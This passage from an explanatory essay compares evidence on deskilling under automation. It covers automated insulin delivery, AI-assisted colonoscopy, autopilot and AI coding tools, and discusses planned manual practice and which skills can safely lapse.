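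Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of an online programming contest site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entry lists of international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with those competitions admitting people who use AI alongside practice and screening out those who use it in place of practice. The data are observational, but the same idea applies to insulin, because two people can have the same results with automated delivery on and very different skills, and only a test with it off will show the difference.

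### How these tests compare with the insulin evidence

The American withdrawal trial is the closest insulin equivalent, though it measured people's glucose and not their skill.

| Study | Unaided results compared with | Unaided practice during the automated period | Change without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before AI | Nearly half of examinations | 6 points lower |
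| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before AI | None planned while AI was in use | No significant change |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* | The same doctors over time | Examinations in half the rooms | No decline |
| Casner and colleagues | The same pilots with automation on | Two of 16 practised fully manual flight | Small for hand-flying, large for navigation |
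| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers without AI | None required | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | People without AI | None required | 6 points lower |
| American withdrawal trial | The same people before automation | Meal doses throughout | Close to the starting level |

Insulin studies have longer and more realistic records than the fraction experiment, which lasted 15 minutes. Some pump users have relied on automation for years.

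### Do frequent handbacks keep a skill alive?

Bainbridge argued that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience controlling the process, so the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. By this reasoning, people on the 670G, who had several exits from automation a week, should have stayed more skilled than people on the 780G, who had about one.

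Nobody appears to have tested this. Comparing users with many exits from automated mode to users with few would not answer the question, because people with poor glucose control had more exits on the 670G.

Exits may also provide little useful practice. Someone who sleeps through an exit at 3 a.m. learns nothing from it. In the daytime, the user typically does a finger-prick test, fixes the sensor or the high glucose, and restarts automation, while the pump supplies basal insulin by itself. Someone who does this several times a week becomes good at restarting automation but gets no practice at injecting with a pen or working out a day's insulin without the pump.

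People also learn poorly from exits caused by high glucose, because they may never find out why it stayed high. Bainbridge observed that operators who are out of practice find it hard to tell whether an odd result comes from a fault in the system or from their own misjudgement. Similarly, if a person's glucose stays at 260 mg/dL after an exit, the cause could be the dose they just took, the dinner they underestimated or a blocked cannula.

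Forced exits also lead people to stop using a system, as happened with the 670G. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A manufacturer that kept exits to give users practice would probably lose the users who most needed the automation.

Planned practice avoids most of these problems because the person chooses a quiet time, is awake, and knows that the equipment works. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that was impractical.

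Aviation has gone furthest in setting rules to maintain manual skills. Casner and colleagues describe US rules under which a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers in good visibility, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months without flying. Time limits like these matter little to airline pilots, who fly constantly but with the automation on. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to encourage more hand-flying. Since 2019 it has required them to train pilots to fly manually when airspeed readings are unreliable.

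Whether such training works depends on what it covers. In the 747 study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training handled the three failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar faults. They also suspect that steering by hand while following the on-screen guide does too little to maintain pilots' instrument skills. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes a similar difficulty in armies, where soldiers must be ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

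The colonoscopy studies complicate the case for practice. The Polish doctors had more unaided practice than any pump user could be asked to do, since nearly half of their examinations took place without AI, yet their results fell. The Norwegian doctors used the software throughout a whole phase and showed no measurable decline after it was removed. If lack of practice were the cause, the Norwegian results should have fallen instead. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may last only while doctors are using the software on other days. If so, the doctors would be looking less carefully because they have got used to the software finding things, and more practice would not necessarily fix that.

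For insulin, a trial of planned practice would be cheap. Participants in the withdrawal trial lost about 2.3 hours a day in range. One such day a month would cost:

2.3 hours ÷ 30 days ≈ 5 minutes a day in range

That is far too little to be clinically meaningful. A planned manual day would also expose an outdated preset basal rate while the user was awake and the sensor was working, rather than on the night the sensor failed. Researchers could randomly assign half of a clinic's patients to a monthly manual day and test everyone after a year on a simulated pump failure. Users would need the right mealtime settings for manual mode, and the pump's low-glucose protection should stay on. Manual days would not teach anyone to inject, so users would need to practice with an insulin pen separately.

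### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change in doctors' work as "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and turn their attention elsewhere. They compare this to the effects of calculators and autopilots. They consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, degraded or wrong. They recommend measuring results with and without AI separately, and scheduling work with the AI switched off.

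A tool should produce better results than people achieved before it arrived. Automated insulin delivery easily does, raising time in range by about ten points, but the Polish software may not. Detection was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it in the same months, but the doctors had achieved 28.4% before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may therefore overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working alone. That argument fails if the fall in detection without AI came from changes in the patients rather than a loss of skill.

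Automatic systems also have to "fail obviously", as Bainbridge put it, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. An algorithm that raises the insulin dose to make up for a partly blocked cannula hides the blockage in this way. A sensor that stops sending readings is a much safer kind of failure, because even a user who has forgotten how to manage without one knows there is a problem.

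Then the fallback has to keep working until the machine recovers or someone competent takes over. Bainbridge saw no need for manual skill where a plant could shut itself down simply and cheaply. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. A colonoscopy can usually wait until the software is working again. A fixed basal rate can also serve as a fallback for some hours, but a pump that has stopped delivering insulin does not leave that much time.

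The last requirement rules out much of programming, because people need the skill to supervise the machine. The quiz by Shen and Tamkin covered debugging, code reading and concepts because programmers use these to check AI-written code. Someone who loses these skills also loses the ability to notice when they need to take back control.

By these standards, patients could reasonably let precise carbohydrate counting lapse. Rough estimates work nearly as well on some systems while automation runs, and a clinic could give each patient a short list of fixed meal doses for days when it isn't running. Patients could also stop calculating basal rates if the pump kept its fallback rate up to date. They would still need to know how to check ketones, replace a failed infusion set and inject insulin, because they may need to do all three within hours of a failure that the pump has not detected.
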